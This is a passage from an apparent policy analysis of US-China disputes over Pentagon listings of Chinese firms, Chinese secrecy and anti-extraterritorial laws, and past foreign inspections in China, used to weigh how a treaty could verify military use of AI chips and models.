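The Chinese version that Alibaba filed with the Hong Kong stock exchange is slightly different, stating that the company 未参与任何军民融合战略, "has not taken part in any military-civil fusion strategy". That is a claim about conduct, whereas the English "part of" could refer only to formal status. Neither version mentions customers. The filing translates "Chinese military company" as 中国军工企业, which ordinarily means a company in the arms industry, so a Chinese reader would probably picture an arms manufacturer rather than an internet company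 that the Pentagon had linked to the industry ministry.

In its lawsuit and other statements, Alibaba has gone further and denied any military ties, which contradicts the unverified White House memo of 2025.

The drug-research company WuXi AppTec said that no Chinese military or government body owned it, controlled it or was affiliated with it, that it provided no services to the armed forces, and that it had no connection with the defence industry or MCF programmes. This denial would be easier to check, because a single PLA contract would disprove the claim about services.

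In its filing, Baidu follows the American statute more closely than Alibaba does and denies being a military-civil fusion contributor to the defence industry. But Baidu's joint laboratory with the defence group CETC is hard to reconcile with calling the allegation "entirely baseless", even if the laboratory does not make the whole of Baidu a military company today.

The Pentagon's published reason for listing all three companies was their affiliation with the industry ministry, which none of these denials addresses. Alibaba could be right that it has no part in MCF and still fit the American definition, so an inspector would learn little from either side's public position.

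### Whether Washington overstretches national security

On the published record, this complaint has some merit, because the court criticised the WuXi listing and the grounds for listing JA Solar are thin. In a critique reprinted by the Shenzhen trade office, a Chinese compliance newsletter accuses the Pentagon of treating routine industrial awards as military assistance and everyday contact with regulators as affiliation. Both criticisms are reasonable, given how little the Pentagon has explained. The newsletter's objection to listing companies for holding certain production licences is less convincing when the licence is for military production, because its purpose is to permit defence work.

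Some American analysts describe the policy in terms close to Beijing's. According to Ynetnews, Craig Singleton of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, told Reuters that the government was treating "the entire technology stack as strategically contested", which he meant to explain the policy rather than criticize it. If he is right, the list is partly a tool of technological competition, and being on it is weaker evidence that a company does military work.

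However, Beijing's own idea of national security is at least as broad. In the same briefing, Lin defended a Chinese ban on dual-use exports to Japan's armed forces. The ban also covers any other user or use that could help enhance Japan's military capabilities, according to the transcript, *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Lin Jian's Regular Press Conference on June 9, 2026* (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2026). An official could apply that wording to a civilian Japanese electronics company as easily as the Pentagon applied its own wording to BYD.

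### Whether the lists discriminate

The 1260H list singles out China by covering only Chinese companies, but it is harder to determine whether Washington has good reason to do so. After losing in a lower court in September 2025, the drone maker DJI argued that the judge had relied on "a single rationale that applies to many companies that have never been listed" (Tom's Hardware's *Judge rules that drone maker DJI is affiliated with China's defense industry* (2025)). The appeals court later refused to require comparisons with such companies, which settled the legal point but did not show that the Pentagon treats similar companies alike.

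The claim that the list suppresses Chinese businesses is harder to judge. Since 30 June 2026 the Pentagon may not sign contracts directly with listed companies, and from 30 June 2027 it may not buy their products through other suppliers. The list does not freeze assets or ban exports. Geopolitechs expects more harm from "overcompliance", in which foreign businesses stop dealing with a listed company without checking whether the law requires it.

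The companies' accounts of the damage vary with their audience. Alibaba and Baidu told investors that their business would not suffer. Hesai, a laser-sensor maker that was suing the Pentagon, described "serious reputational injury", a fall in its share price and lost business, according to Hindustan Times' *U.S. Expands List of Chinese Tech Companies it Says Assists Beijing's Military*. Companies have reason to reassure shareholders and to emphasise harm in court, so neither kind of statement is neutral evidence. Fakti.bg reports that Alibaba ended its relationships with dozens of Washington lobbyists after its listing.

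Beijing complains about "state power" but leaves out that Chinese companies have used American courts to restrain it. The smartphone maker Xiaomi, for example, was removed from an earlier Pentagon list in May 2021 after nearly four months of litigation.

China's retaliation also weakens its case. At a press conference on 25 June, the commerce ministry said that the American companies it had penalised were "all military-related enterprises" (MOFCOM (2026)). Some clearly are, such as Oshkosh Defense, but the ministry also penalised MP Materials and USA Rare Earth, whose minerals go into electric cars as well as missiles. The label has some basis for MP Materials, since the Pentagon agreed to buy a stake in it in 2025. But the ministry's announcement gave no reasons for individual companies, whereas the Pentagon does give reasons, though often only a single line. Chinese officials would reply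 that they were only responding to an American provocation.

### The argument that every country does it

An older defence is that civil-military cooperation is normal everywhere and that Washington applies a double standard. Foreign ministry spokespeople made this argument in 2020, when Trump's first administration was citing MCF to justify visa and investment bans.

The factual part of the claim is sound, since America's civilian and defence sectors appear more closely linked than China's. An American official who treats any contact between a Chinese AI company and the PLA as sinister has to explain why OpenAI's Pentagon contract is different.

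Americans usually answer that companies in the United States can refuse, as Anthropic did, though it suffered some harm as a result. That difference matters more for fairness than for verification, because inspectors would learn little about a model's purpose from knowing whether its developer had consented.

It would also have been awkward for Beijing to argue in June 2026 that working with the armed forces was normal. Officials would have seemed to concede that Alibaba did so, while the company was telling investors and an American court that it did not. That may help explain why the ministries' statements kept to discrimination and national security, though their general move away from the term "military-civil fusion" could also explain it.

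### The right to peaceful technology

At the United Nations, China presents restrictions on technology as a problem for developing countries. In December 2021 the General Assembly adopted, over American opposition, a Chinese-sponsored resolution on international cooperation in peaceful uses of technology. China has sponsored further resolutions since. The 2021 text urges states not to maintain restrictions on peaceful technology that conflict with their obligations, but preserves their duty to prevent the spread of weapons. China's arms-control white paper of November 2025 also discusses peaceful uses and non-proliferation together.

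Many developing countries depend on imported equipment, and a supplier can use security as a pretext for protecting its own industry. But a supplier may also have good grounds to suspect that a buyer will pass equipment to its army. The resolution provides no way to tell these cases apart, which leaves states to argue over which restrictions are legitimate.

The right to acquire technology is also different from a right to refuse questions about its use. The Non-Proliferation Treaty pairs a right to peaceful nuclear energy with the safeguards described earlier. A similar bargain for AI would give countries access to chips in return for accepting inspections. China's peaceful-uses argument is compatible with that bargain but does not include it.

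The argument is not much use against the 1260H list, which limits what the Pentagon buys from Chinese companies but not what those companies can import. It fits American controls on AI chips better, and it could become important if Washington made inspections a condition of chip sales.

### Foreign investigators and data in China

Chinese officials reserve a different charge, "improper extraterritorial jurisdiction", for foreign authorities that try to apply their laws to people or data in China. The State Council's Decree 835 of April 2026 gave the justice ministry power to block such measures (Xinhua, *Regulations of the People's Republic of China on Countering Foreign Improper Extraterritorial*, 2026). The ministry must consider whether a foreign measure breaks international law, whether the foreign country has an appropriate connection with the conduct, and whether the measure harms China's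 security, sovereignty or development interests, or the rights of its citizens and companies.

The ministry first used the decree on 15 May, against a European Commission investigation into whether foreign subsidies had given Nuctech, a state-owned maker of security scanners, an unfair advantage in Europe. The Commission had asked Nuctech's European subsidiaries for employees' emails, which were on the parent company's servers in China. The ministry declared the request improper and forbade anyone to help carry it out.

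Mei (2026), in *China's Countering Improper Foreign Extraterritorial Jurisdiction Regulation Blocked EU's Extraterritorial Data Acquisition*, explains that the ministry's stated grounds were that the Commission had asked for too much data and had pressed Chinese banks for large amounts of unrelated information held in China. Mei infers that Beijing also objected to a foreign authority taking data from Chinese territory on its own initiative, although the ministry did not cite the lack of a proper connection with Europe.

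The European case is strong in one respect, because the subsidiaries were European companies doing business in Europe, and a company should not be able to keep its records from a regulator simply by storing them abroad. But Beijing's concern also arises outside China. Microsoft spent years fighting an American demand for emails stored in Ireland. A server may hold messages unrelated to the investigation, so the breadth of the Commission's request matters, and outsiders cannot judge it without seeing the request.

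Nuctech's subsidiaries now risk a European fine if they withhold the emails and Chinese penalties if they hand them over. Mei finds that neither legal system would excuse a violation because the other required it. China has little practical means of penalizing a subsidiary with no Chinese assets, but it can easily penalize the parent company and its staff.

In August the ministry used the decree again, against the Commission's investigation of the online retailer JD.com, which wanted to buy the German electronics chain Ceconomy (Xinhua's *China to bolster opening up with better legal framework for foreign-related affairs* (2026)). Neither case concerned military work. But the same conflict would arise if an American regulator asked a Chinese AI developer's California office for training logs stored in Hangzhou, and those logs could be much more sensitive than a scanner company's emails.

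### What a firm may not tell an inspector

China has been building up its defences against foreign sanctions since 2020. The state-media commentary *特殊时刻,两部反制新规全方位保护中国海外利益*, by 玉渊谭天, says the earlier defences mostly concerned trade, while Decree 835 also protects companies in disputes over data security and judicial assistance. Several other laws restrict disclosure without mentioning sanctions.

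| Rule | What a firm may not do | Who can give permission |
|---|---|---|
| Data Security Law (2021) | Give a foreign court or law-enforcement body any data stored in China | The competent Chinese authority |
| State Secrets Law (revised 2024) | Reveal state secrets, which can include defence and scientific work | The authorities responsible for the secret |
| Counter-Espionage Law (revised 2023) | Illegally supply foreigners with material related to national security or interests | The law has no separate permission procedure |
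| Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law (2021) | Help carry out a discriminatory foreign restriction | The law has no exemption procedure |
| Commerce ministry's Blocking Rules (2021) | Comply with a foreign measure that the ministry has prohibited | The commerce ministry |
| Decree 834 on supply chains (2026) | Help collect supply-chain information in breach of Chinese law | Depends on the law concerned |
| Decree 835 on foreign jurisdiction (2026) | Help carry out a foreign measure that China considers improper | The justice ministry, through a joint procedure with other agencies |

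The clearest ban is in Article 36 of the Data Security Law, which forbids giving any data stored in China to a foreign court or law-enforcement agency without approval. A Chinese cloud company would need approval to give an American export-control investigator even a customer's name from its servers. It is less clear whether the article would cover an inspectorate created by treaty, which might be neither a court nor a law-enforcement agency.

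Under the State Secrets Law, whether information is secret depends more on its content than on who asks for it. If a defence institute rented part of a commercial data centre, the institute's identity, the purpose of its model or even the dates of its training run could be secret. The company running the data centre might then be unable to explain why it was refusing to answer questions, because the explanation would reveal that it had a secret customer. The 2024 revision also required state bodies to protect "work secrets", information that is not formally secret but could do some harm if leaked.

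The Counter-Espionage Law is the hardest for an engineer to follow. Before 2023 it dealt mainly with state secrets and intelligence. The 2023 revision added other documents, data and materials "related to national security and interests", without defining the phrase. Even if a training log has no secret marking, an engineer might not know whether it is safe to show to a foreigner.

The NPC Standing Committee's *中华人民共和国反外国制裁法* (Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law, 2021) lets Beijing punish people who take part, directly or indirectly, in making or applying discriminatory measures against Chinese citizens and companies. Someone inspecting a Chinese firm could therefore be at risk as well as the firm, particularly if the findings led the United States to blacklist a company. The State Council's 2025 rules for implementing the law, *实施《中华人民共和国反外国制裁法》的规定*, extend countermeasures to foreign organisations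 and individuals who assist or support acts that endanger China's security or development interests. A private auditor working for a foreign government could fall into that category.

The Blocking Rules, the commerce ministry's *阻断外国法律与措施不当域外适用办法* (2021), are narrower. They apply when a foreign law interferes with a Chinese company's normal business with a third country, and they require the company to report the problem within 30 days. The ministry issued its first order under them on 2 May 2026, telling people in China not to comply with American sanctions on five oil refineries (Debevoise's *China Triggers Its Counter-Sanctions and Anti-Extraterritorial Jurisdiction Regulations* (2026)). An inspector who only counted chips at a Chinese site would probably not trigger them.

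Decree 834 could affect the chip count. Mondaq's *Two Regulations, One Direction* (2026) explains that Article 13 of the decree covers audits, questionnaires and site visits that collect supply-chain information in China. Article 13 makes these activities riskier where they breach existing laws on data or national security, but does not ban them. Someone tracing AI chips from an importer to a data centre would be collecting such information.

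Under Decree 835, a company can ask the justice ministry for permission to cooperate with a measure that the ministry has declared improper. It must state why it needs to cooperate and how much it wants to disclose. Officials can then approve disclosure within a set scope. Companies that disobey face fines, asset freezes and bans on transferring data, according to Mondaq's *Caught In The Crossfire* (2026). Neither of the 2026 decrees has detailed guidelines or defines its key terms, so officials have wide discretion.

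Several of these laws could apply to one request. Suppose an American official asks the operator of the shared cluster described earlier for its customer records, chip invoices and power readings. If the official works for a law-enforcement agency, the operator needs approval under the Data Security Law to send any of them. The customer records may contain a state secret because one customer is a defence institute. The invoices are supply-chain information. The power readings could show when the institute trains its models, so a cautious lawyer would advise the operator not to send them either, even though they look like ordinary engineering data.

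These laws are another reason not to treat a refusal as evidence of cheating. A wholly civilian company would also have to refuse much of the request until it had permission, and might refuse the rest on its lawyers' advice.

### Unilateral inquiries and agreed verification

Most of Beijing's complaints are about foreign governments acting alone. The Pentagon wrote the criteria, gathered the evidence and announced the conclusions itself. The European Commission applied European law to emails held in China. Neither had agreed with Beijing on what it could ask or offered China a similar right to question American or European companies.

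Under reciprocal verification, both governments would accept the same rules in advance, and Chinese inspectors could ask an American developer the same questions. This would answer the complaint about discrimination and much of the complaint about jurisdiction, since an inspection that China had accepted by treaty would not impose foreign law.

Chinese law leaves room for such an arrangement. Article 36 of the Data Security Law requires officials to handle foreign requests under China's treaties, or on the basis of equality and reciprocity. Decree 835 targets measures that violate international law, and its Article 4 provides for treaties or consultations when China and another state claim jurisdiction over the same conduct. Lin Jian made a similar distinction on 9 June when a reporter asked about European plans to seize tankers carrying Russian oil. He opposed "illicit unilateral sanctions"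 that lacked a basis in international law or the authority of the UN Security Council.

In its June statements, Beijing did not propose reciprocal inspections of technology companies or say that it would accept them. When the commerce ministry called for "non-discriminatory treatment", it was asking Washington to drop the listings, not to open American laboratories. Beijing's reciprocity has so far been punitive: it answered the Pentagon's procurement ban with one of its own.

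Some of Beijing's objections would also remain under a treaty. The justice ministry complained that the Commission had asked for too much data, and a verification system that required contracts, training records and interviews would need far more data. Decree 835 treats harm to China's security and development interests as a separate consideration from breaches of international law. Officials who worried that inspectors would learn about the PLA's projects would still worry if China had agreed to the inspections.

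The official language therefore fits a government willing to accept agreed verification, but it fits equally well a government that dislikes all inspection and finds unilateral inquiries easier to criticise. One practical test would be whether Beijing would change its own rules. A treaty could require China to protect employees who made specified disclosures, and to name an authority that would approve those disclosures in advance. Without that protection, the security services might later decide that an engineer should not have answered an inspector's question about a customer.

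## When foreign inspectors have been let into Chinese firms

Two American agencies already inspect in China with Beijing's consent. The Commerce Department visits companies that have bought controlled American equipment, and an audit regulator inspects the accounting firms that audit Chinese companies listed in the United States. Beijing resisted both for years before agreeing to procedures for them. A few months after the first full audit inspections, Chinese authorities detained five employees of a private American firm and later fined the firm for conducting investigations without approval.

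### Visits to check exported equipment

An end-use check is a visit or inquiry to confirm that a buyer is using an exported item where and how it said it would. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department's export-control office, makes some checks before it licenses a sale, to see whether the buyer is genuine, and others after delivery, to see whether the goods are where they should be.

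In an exchange of letters in April 2004, BIS and China's commerce ministry agreed on procedures for such visits and a way for the two governments to discuss problems. BIS had complained for years about poor Chinese cooperation, according to FreightWaves' *China to ease stance on U.S. export end-use checks*, and the Americans hoped that better checks would let them export more high technology.

In October 2004 Kenneth Juster, the American official responsible for export controls, said his teams were keeping to the agreed schedule of visits without "any resistance" and had found no diversion of goods from their declared use (USINFO, 2004). This was weak evidence that none had occurred, because a company that expects visitors can prepare for them. In April 2006 the two governments were still calling full implementation of the understanding "essential" to high-technology trade (BIS, 2006), which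 hints that implementation was incomplete.

BIS's *Revisions and Clarification of Export and Reexport Controls* (2007) required American sellers to obtain a statement from the Chinese ministry for most exports that needed a licence and were worth more than $50,000. The statement covered the buyer and the intended use. The ministry would therefore vouch for buyers and also help to arrange the visits that checked whether its statements were correct.

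The same rule let BIS approve some Chinese companies in advance as "validated end-users", which could receive certain goods without a licence for each shipment. The programme was an early form of the actor test. In *Lowering U.S. Controls on Militarily Useful Exports to China* (2008), the Wisconsin Project on Nuclear Arms Control, a research group, criticised BIS for choosing companies it considered exclusively civilian and trusting them with products that were also useful for making weapons.

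By 2022, many requests for visits had gone unmet. Nazak Nikakhtar, a former Commerce official, said the ministry had routinely "constrained" the checks and sometimes allowed only half a day for one (Export Compliance Daily, 2022).

A half-day inspection can detect a large diversion of chips but may miss a small one. Suppose inspectors at the 10,000-chip cluster described earlier read the serial number of one randomly chosen chip a minute for four hours, checking 240 in total. If the operator has moved 500 chips to a PLA site, the inspectors are almost certain to find at least one missing. If it has moved 20, their chance is about 38 percent.

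### The 60-day deadlines

On 7 October 2022 BIS set deadlines for the checks. If a host government's inaction prevents a check within 60 days of BIS's request, BIS puts the company on its Unverified List, which names foreign parties it cannot vouch for and restricts exports to them. After another 60 days without a check, BIS begins the process of adding the company to the more restrictive Entity List. For companies already on the Unverified List, the second period began on 7 October, as Akin Gump's *BIS Announces Significant Changes to How It Administers Unverified and Entity Lists* explains.

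On the same day, BIS added 31 Chinese organisations to the Unverified List and removed nine. The best-known addition was Yangtze Memory Technologies, a memory-chip maker. Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Adds 31 Including YMTC to Unverified List* (2022) quotes Matthew Axelrod, who ran export enforcement, as saying that the policy was meant to prevent the diversion of American technology.

Wilson Sonsini's *BIS Announces New End-Use Check Policy* points out that the policy can punish a company for its government's delay. This gives the company a reason to press the ministry for a visit, though it may seem unfair. A wholly civilian manufacturer willing to show BIS its machines could otherwise do little if an official never replied.

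The pressure seems to have worked for some companies. By the end of 2022 BIS had confirmed that 27 more organisations were genuine and taken them off the Unverified List, according to *US Commerce Department Adds Dozens of High-Tech Chinese Companies to Entity List*. China was also relaxing its pandemic restrictions at about that time, so the threat may not have been the only cause.

The title of that account suggests that dozens of other Chinese companies fared worse. The Entity List also covers companies that BIS considers a security risk for other reasons, so the number of additions does not measure how often Beijing blocked a visit. A company removed from the Unverified List has satisfied BIS that it is a reliable buyer of American goods, but it may still have connections with the PLA.

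### Civilian-use conditions on AI chips

End-use checks became more relevant to AI in January 2026, when the Commerce Department said it would consider licences to sell Nvidia's H200 chip to China case by case. As announced, the rule bars Chinese buyers from using the chips for military purposes and requires them to show adequate security procedures. An independent laboratory in the United States must also test the chips before export.

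The laboratory confirms how powerful a chip is, but the rule provides no equally independent check on how the buyer uses it. The exporter certifies that the conditions are met, and the buyer promises to obey them. BIS can later ask for an end-use check, but it would need the Chinese ministry's cooperation.

Inspectors could more easily confirm that the chips had stayed in place than enforce the ban on military use. The cloud company in the earlier example could rent 2,000 of its chips to a defence institute without moving any of them, and inspectors who only counted chips would find nothing wrong.

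Remote use also makes the timing of a visit more important. A factory would struggle to retrieve a large machine from an arms plant before inspectors arrived, but a cloud company could end a customer's job in minutes. Besides examining the chips, inspectors would therefore need evidence covering the months between visits, such as tamper-resistant activity records.

### Why China kept American inspectors from audit papers

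Auditors keep working papers, including calculations, interview notes and copies of documents, that show how they reached their opinion of a company's accounts. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which Congress created in 2002, reads these papers to judge whether the auditors of companies listed in the United States have done their work properly. It inspects audit firms in more than 50 jurisdictions, but until 2022 Chinese authorities prevented it from fully inspecting those in mainland China and Hong Kong.

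The dispute was about both secrecy and who would control inspections. Article 177 of China's Securities Law forbids foreign securities regulators to investigate or gather evidence directly in China, and nobody may send documents about securities business out of the country without official approval. The Americans wanted to inspect in China, alone or alongside Chinese officials. The Chinese side wanted them to rely entirely on Chinese supervision, according to a 2022 commentary by the Chinese law firm Han Kun.

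The two governments tried several partial solutions. In October 2012 a PCAOB delegation watched the China Securities Regulatory Commission (CSRC) inspect one of the four big international accounting firms. In May 2013 China agreed to supply audit papers for particular investigations, except those containing state secrets. WilmerHale's *PCAOB and China Reach Agreement on Sharing Information* noted at the time that the agreement did not allow routine inspections. The CSRC says it helped with a trial inspection of one Chinese firm in 2017 and then proposed joint inspections several times, as Xinhua reported in May 2020. The CSRC sent a fourth version of its proposal that August, according to China's State Council.

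The PCAOB gave a different account in December 2021, when it formally declared that China was blocking its work. It said that Chinese authorities had insisted on a cooperation agreement and then taken positions that stopped the two sides from completing one or carrying it out fully. Both accounts can be true, because Beijing would have seen a joint inspection led by Chinese officials as an offer of access, and Washington as a limit on it.

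### The threat of delisting

In December 2020, Congress passed the Holding Foreign Companies Accountable Act, which requires American markets to stop trading a company's shares if the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board cannot fully inspect its auditor for three years in a row. Congress later shortened the period to two years. When the Senate passed the bill in May 2020, the China Securities Regulatory Commission accused it of politicising securities regulation.

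The December 2021 declaration covered 35 accounting firms in mainland China and 28 in Hong Kong, according to Linklaters' *China provides complete access to PCAOB to inspect audit firms*. A year later, 173 companies were on the American list of those at risk of removal from American exchanges, including Alibaba, Baidu and the oil company Sinopec, according to China Briefing's *US Securities Body Gains Full Access to Audit Records*. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American markets, estimated in *PCAOB Agreement with China on Audit Inspections and Investigations* that about 200 companies, together worth between $1 trillion and $2 trillion, could be delisted.

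Some of the most sensitive companies could avoid inspection by giving up their American listings. On 12 August 2022, two weeks before the governments reached an agreement, Sinopec and four other large state-owned companies announced that they would leave the New York Stock Exchange. A leading AI developer might similarly leave the American market if inspection were only a condition of doing business there.

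### Two descriptions of one agreement

The PCAOB, the US audit regulator, signed a protocol with China's securities regulator (the CSRC) and finance ministry on 26 August 2022. This followed nearly 20 years of American efforts, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-China Auditing Agreement and Issues for Congress* (2022). Each side then published its own summary of the protocol, and the law firm Han Kun compared the two.

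| Question | American description | Chinese description |
|---|---|---|
| Who chooses what to inspect? | The PCAOB alone | The two sides discuss inspection plans in advance |
| How do inspectors get the papers? | They see complete papers with nothing removed | They receive the papers through Chinese regulators |
| How do they question staff? | They have direct access to everyone involved | Chinese officials take part and assist |
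| What happens to sensitive data? | Inspectors view it under special conditions and may keep what they need | Special procedures protect personal and other specified data |
| Who may inspect whom? | The summaries concern American inspections | Each side may inspect accounting firms in the other's territory |

The American and Chinese descriptions differ mostly in emphasis. For example, the PCAOB could choose an audit on its own and then ask the CSRC to deliver the papers. This let American officials say they had full discretion, while Chinese officials could say that no foreigner had taken documents without going through Chinese authorities.

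The procedure for sensitive papers controlled how inspectors handled restricted data but did not stop them from learning it. Inspectors could see the whole file, but they viewed "restricted data", such as information identifying individuals, in a private setting under a "view only" process. They could still keep restricted data if they needed it to support their findings. The PCAOB could also pass it to the SEC, which could use it for any of its purposes, including enforcement, according to Winston & Strawn's *Updates on Audit Oversight Cooperation Between US PCAOB and Chinese Authorities*.

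Beijing could accept this partly because it expected the papers to contain few secrets. CFO Brew's *The US and China say they've reached agreement on audits* (2022) reports that the CSRC said they generally held no state secrets, personal information or large amounts of user data. Davis Polk's *U.S. and Chinese regulators made progress on PCAOB oversight* reports that the CSRC, when asked about sensitive content, also pointed to planned changes in China's confidentiality rules. Inspectors with full access to an auditor's file would still not see any secrets the company had withheld from the auditor.

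Che and Zuo (2023), of the University of Science and Technology of China, were more worried. They warned that the arrangement could send important data abroad and that the first American recipient might pass it on.

### Nine weeks in Hong Kong

After signing the protocol, the PCAOB sent more than 30 staff to Hong Kong for nine weeks, from September to November 2022, to test whether Chinese officials would keep their side of the agreement. According to PCAOB (2022), the PCAOB checked whether it could choose its targets alone, see and keep complete audit papers, and question anyone who had worked on an audit.

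The inspectors chose two accounting firms, KPMG Huazhen in mainland China and PricewaterhouseCoopers in Hong Kong, and sought out the kinds of audit that China had previously withheld, including those of large state-owned companies and companies in sensitive industries. They began with five audits, then added two in which the firm had assisted another auditor, and an eighth after one firm disclosed something new on the first day of fieldwork. This freedom to add audits was important because the firms could otherwise have prepared for a fixed list.

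The PCAOB reported that Chinese officials supplied the requested papers without removing anything and met two deadlines for transferring copies. The PCAOB had also given the CSRC a list of witnesses for separate investigations into possible misconduct. The CSRC arranged for the witnesses to appear, and the PCAOB finished taking testimony on 11 November, as planned.

On 15 December the PCAOB announced that it had complete access and withdrew its declaration of the previous year, which stopped the countdown to delisting. The judgement was the PCAOB's own, and outsiders could not watch the inspections, but the agency does not seem to have been lenient with the firms. In reports published in May 2023 it found serious deficiencies in seven of the eight audits. *PCAOB在上海进行审计检查 主席现场观摩* (Caixin, 2026) reports that it penalised three partners of KPMG's Chinese firm in March 2024.

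The arrangement has lasted. The PCAOB has to reconsider China's cooperation at least once a year, and in late 2025 its *Board Determinations Under the Holding Foreign Companies Accountable Act* listed no finding of obstruction in force against any country. In October 2026 its chairman, Demetrios Logothetis, spent four days in mainland China, the first such visit by a head of the agency. He watched inspectors at work in Shanghai, which shows that their access extends beyond Hong Kong, and met the CSRC's chairman and a vice finance minister in Beijing. China Economic Review's *US top auditor visits China for inspections* (2026) reports that Washington was stepping up its scrutiny of the agreement at the time.

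### Private investigators in 2023

In March 2023 the authorities closed the Beijing office of Mintz Group, an American company that researches businesses for clients, and detained five of its Chinese employees. CNN (2023) describes this as part of a wider crackdown on consulting firms in the name of national security.

That July, Beijing's statistics bureau fined Mintz for conducting "foreign-related statistical investigations" without approval. Insurance Journal (2023) reports that the bureau counted 37 such investigations between March 2019 and July 2022. It confiscated 5.34 million yuan in earnings and added a penalty of the same size, for a total of about $1.5 million. According to Michigan Public (2025), officials did not make clear which statistics were involved. Other firms would therefore have learned little from the case about how to avoid the same offence.

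The authorities also targeted the Shanghai office of the consultancy Bain & Company, and Capvision, a firm that connects clients with industry specialists. State television accused Capvision of helping foreign clients obtain secrets, including some from the defence sector. If that was true of some clients, Beijing had a legitimate concern. But an honest investor checking whether a Chinese supplier sold to the PLA might also need to speak to someone in the defence industry.

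Mintz said in March 2025 that all five employees detained about two years earlier were free. By then it had closed its Beijing and Hong Kong offices. Wong (2025), in *China frees Mintz employees as it woos top global companies*, describes the release as an apparent attempt to attract foreign firms when investment was falling.

The published penalty does not explain why the employees spent two years in detention. Neither Mintz nor Capvision was inspecting under an agreement between governments, so their treatment is poor evidence of how Beijing would treat treaty inspectors. It is better evidence of the danger to Chinese staff who gather information for foreigners without official approval. An AI agreement that relied on private auditors would have to protect their local employees as well as the visiting inspectors.

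### How the cases differ

| | End-use checks | Audit inspections | Private investigations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who wanted the information? | BIS | The PCAOB | Companies' clients |
| Who mediated? | China's commerce ministry | The CSRC and finance ministry | No state agency |
| What could refusal cost? | Access to American technology | Access to American stock markets | A client might cancel a deal |
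| Where did the work take place? | At the buyer's site | First in Hong Kong, later also in Shanghai | Offices in Beijing, Shanghai and elsewhere |
| What did they examine? | Equipment and evidence of its use | Auditors' papers and staff | Business information and specialists' knowledge |

In both official cases, a Chinese agency could authorise cooperation and take responsibility for it within the government. An accountant who testified to the PCAOB did so because the CSRC had arranged it, whereas no agency had done the same for Mintz's employees. The American side could also penalise refusal. Neither condition would have been enough alone. The CSRC had discussed audits with the PCAOB for years without allowing full inspections, and American threats would not have worked if no Chinese official had been able to grant access.

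Most of the documented cooperation came after the threats. The CSRC began handing over papers for PCAOB investigations in April 2022, during the delisting countdown but before the August agreement. This suggests that pressure can change Beijing's position, but only where Chinese companies need something the other government controls. If China made enough advanced chips of its own, a threat to withhold American ones would achieve less.

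Neither arrangement is reciprocal in practice. Under the end-use understanding, American officials visit Chinese companies. China Justice Observer's *China and US Sign Audit Oversight Cooperation Agreement* reports that, according to the CSRC, the audit protocol gives both sides the same rights. But few American companies sell shares in China, so Chinese officials have little reason to inspect auditors in New York. An AI agreement would be different because China would want to examine OpenAI's computers as much as the United States would want to examine Alibaba's.

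### Whether the methods would work for AI

Inspectors could count chips in a data centre using much the same method as for checking other exported equipment. But BIS asks about goods that came from the United States, and a treaty inspector would also have to count Chinese-made chips. BIS has no export records for those chips, so China would have to supply the records.

Training data is much harder to inspect than audit papers. The PCAOB's staff read thousands of pages in Hong Kong, but the version of Llama that PLA-linked researchers adapted was trained on about a trillion tokens, or two billion pages at 500 tokens a page. Thirty inspectors each reading a page a minute for eight hours a day would need about 380 years to read it all. Inspectors would have to search the data with software, and Chinese officials would want to know what else the software could find and what data it kept.

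A viewing room would not help with model weights either, because inspectors have to run a model to learn what it can do. The PCAOB can take away the audit files it thinks it needs, but those files describe a company's business. If inspectors could do the same at an AI company, they might leave with a copy of the weights, which are a large part of what the company has to sell.

Customer records are the closest match between what the PCAOB's inspectors may see and what an AI inspector would need. An auditor who checks a cloud company's income would probably examine some of its contracts, so the PCAOB's inspectors may already see a few customers' names. But they are there to assess the auditor's work rather than to find PLA customers, and a handful of large contracts would be enough for that. An AI inspector would also need to see the small contracts, because a defence institute can adapt a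 model with very little computing power.

Beijing also has more to lose from an AI inspection than from an audit inspection. An audit inspection that goes badly for China may lead to a fine for an accounting firm and a loss of investor confidence in a company, whereas an AI inspection may reveal a secret defence project to a rival. The CSRC could say that audit papers seldom contain state secrets, but no Chinese official could honestly say the same about a data centre whose customers include the PLA.

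The precedents are therefore encouraging about procedure, but only weakly encouraging about whether China would accept AI inspections.

### What an AI inspection could copy

Treaty negotiators could copy the division of work used in the audits, in which inspectors choose what to examine and a Chinese agency delivers it by a deadline. Choosing would let inspectors follow up on unexpected findings, and delivery through the agency would give staff some legal protection. But the agency should not be able to veto the inspectors' choices or shorten visits as the commerce ministry reportedly did.

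Inspectors could also test difficult cases before declaring that the system works, as the PCAOB did. For AI, a trial might include a commercial data centre with one defence customer and a university that does some work for the PLA. If China allowed access only to purely civilian sites during the trial, the United States would learn that before it relied on the agreement. China could run the same trial at an American company with a Pentagon contract.

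The two governments would need to write down in advance what counted as adequate access, as the PCAOB did with its three tests, and review it every year. They could add deadlines like those BIS uses, with a warning after 60 days and a stronger response after 120. But a large training run can finish within 120 days, so requests about a run in progress would need an answer within days. The penalty should fall on the government that caused the delay, so that a company isn't punished for obeying its own country's secrecy laws.

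Inspectors would have to follow stricter rules than auditors on what information they could keep. Inspectors could examine customer records in a viewing room and take away only an agreed conclusion, such as whether any customer appeared on a list of defence bodies. They could examine weights and training data in the neutral data centre described earlier. Hong Kong was a workable first meeting place for auditors, but Washington would be unlikely to leave American model weights in a city that Beijing controls. A reciprocal AI agreement would therefore probably need a site in a third country.
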